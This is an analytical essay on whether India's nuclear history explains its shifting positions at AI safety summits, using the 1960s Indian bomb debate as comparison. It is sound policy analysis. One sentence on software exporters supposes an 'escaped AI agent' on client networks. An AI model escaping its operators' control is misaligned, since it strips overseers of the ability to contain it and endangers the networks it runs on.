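India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration fifteen years after its nuclear exemption. If India's grievance were permanent, the summit would have been the occasion to show it, because a recognised nuclear power had called it to discuss the dangers of a technology in which a few rich countries led. Six months later, India also signed the stronger ministerial statement in Seoul.

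Perhaps the exemption had resolved the grievance by then. That would explain India's language in 2023 and 2024, but not its cooler language in 2025 and 2026. India's nuclear history did not change between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, so it cannot by itself explain the shift. In those two years, Donald Trump returned to office, the summits turned to investment, and India became a host with its own agenda.

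The nuclear explanation is strongest if some event revived memories of India's nuclear history, and the obvious candidate is the loss of access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. That loss probably encouraged the columns published that September, but the New Delhi declaration had left out safety four months earlier, and Waslekar's "inverse NPT" was already a year old.

### What the bomb debate of the 1960s shows

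The nuclear explanation also assumes that grievance dominated Indian thinking about the bomb. Mukherjee and Sagar provide the best reason to doubt this. They examined journals, periodicals, party manifestos and speeches by Indians outside the innermost circle of government after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. They found that people on both sides of the debate over the bomb argued mostly about cost, the Chinese threat and the value of foreign protection, whereas earlier scholars had said that moral aversion held India back.

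Opponents of the bomb said India could not afford it. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri refused to spend millions on nuclear arms amid poverty and unemployment. R. K. Nehru, a former official, argued that a few explosions do not make a nuclear power, since industrial Britain had needed 13 years to build a modest arsenal. D. Som Dutt, a retired general and the first director of the institute that is now MP-IDSA, doubted that even small nuclear weapons would work in the Himalayas without setting off a wider war.

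Supporters of an Indian bomb made equally practical arguments. The economist Raj Krishna wanted a small nuclear stockpile, built with a superpower's help, because he thought American power would not deter the limited attacks that China was likely to make. Sisir Gupta dismissed the objection about cost by asking whether the United States should have given up its space programme because Harlem was poor.

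Today's argument about whether India should build frontier AI closely resembles the earlier one about nuclear weapons. Vembu says the money has better uses, as Shastri did. R. K. Nehru's point about a few explosions also applies to a single frontier model, because India would have to improve on it every year. Mohandas Pai's request for 500 billion rupees a year follows Gupta's argument. People can reach all these positions by thinking about money and rivals, without a sense of grievance.

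Even the Indian case against the NPT was partly practical. In 1968, while the superpowers' draft was under discussion, B. Ramesh Babu argued that India should not give up its nuclear option while China stayed outside the treaty and nobody offered a credible guarantee against nuclear blackmail. He also warned that the superpowers might one day reach an understanding with China, and President Richard Nixon went to Beijing four years later. Mohan's worry about an American and Chinese condominium is much like Babu's warning, and it rests as much on how great powers behave as on how they once treated India.

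The Indian public cared little about nuclear war in the early 1960s. A study compared opinion before and after the 1962 war with China and found that fear of Chinese aggression had risen by 21 percentage points, but people still ranked living standards, technical progress and employment well above military strength. None of the 4,380 people in its two samples listed nuclear war among India's most worrying problems. The polling came before China's first nuclear test, but it suggests that low public concern about a remote catastrophe is older than India's objections to the NPT.

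Mukherjee and Sagar acknowledge several limits to their study. They call the Chinese test a relatively easy case, because it was bound to make people think about power. Most of the writers they studied did not make policy, so leaders may still have felt the moral aversion that earlier scholars described. Practical arguments might also have concealed moral ones. They reply that writers would use practical arguments only if some readers found them persuasive, and that a moral case would have been less embarrassing than admitting India's weakness. The first reply seems stronger to me than the second, since a government can be embarrassed and still prefer to talk about cost. The study also tests for idealism, not grievance, and a person can resent a rule while calculating carefully how to respond to it, as Jaswant Singh did in 1998.

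### Which explanation fits which behaviour

These tests rest on few cases, and no other country combines India's nuclear history with its size, poverty and rivalry with China. Indonesia shows that a country can put development first without that history, while Pakistan, with a similar history, took the opposite position to India's on autonomous weapons. Neither case shows how much nuclear history contributes to India's response to AI risk, and cabinet papers could change this assessment.

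India emphasizes access and development mainly because it wants to lead the Global South. Mohan points out that China's strength in computing, hardware and advanced models lets it offer developing countries a wider package than India can. India therefore has a reason to compete on useful applications, where it has some achievements. Its software-services industry gives it another reason for this emphasis, since exporters need the newest models and fear for entry-level jobs. But those exporters also run their clients' networks and would benefit from early warning of an escaped AI agent, so the industry's interests explain India's requests better than its omissions.

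India's position behind the AI frontier explains the ministry's remark that it has no reason to pause, but not India's absence from the UN Call. The government's dislike of mandatory rules at home fits that absence better.

Alignment with Washington through Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, explains some choices well. Together with distrust of Beijing, it accounts for India's absence from China's AI organisation, and it may have influenced the mild wording in New Delhi. Mohan thinks membership follows naturally from India's deep ties to the American technology industry. When the founding members left India out in December 2025, it sought entry, which it gained during its own summit in February 2026. That India sought to join the group rather than denounce it as an exclusive club suggests that grievance does not rule its strategic community.

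But alignment also has limits as an explanation, since other members of the group signed the UN Call. Little more than a week after signing the group's San Francisco Declaration, India voted for the Russian draft that the United States opposed.

Nuclear history explains some Indians' fears better than it explains the government's actions. It is the most natural source of the worry that Washington and Beijing will write the rules for everyone else, and it probably makes Indian diplomats more suspicious of such rules and more likely to prefer forums where they have a veto. It does not account for India's votes on autonomous weapons, which military interest is enough to explain, or for its absence from the UN Call.

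A binding treaty on frontier AI that applied the same limits and inspections to every country would test the nuclear explanation much better. If that explanation is right, India would join, as it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. If India cares mainly about its freedom to build AI and its access to American models, it would find reasons to stay out.
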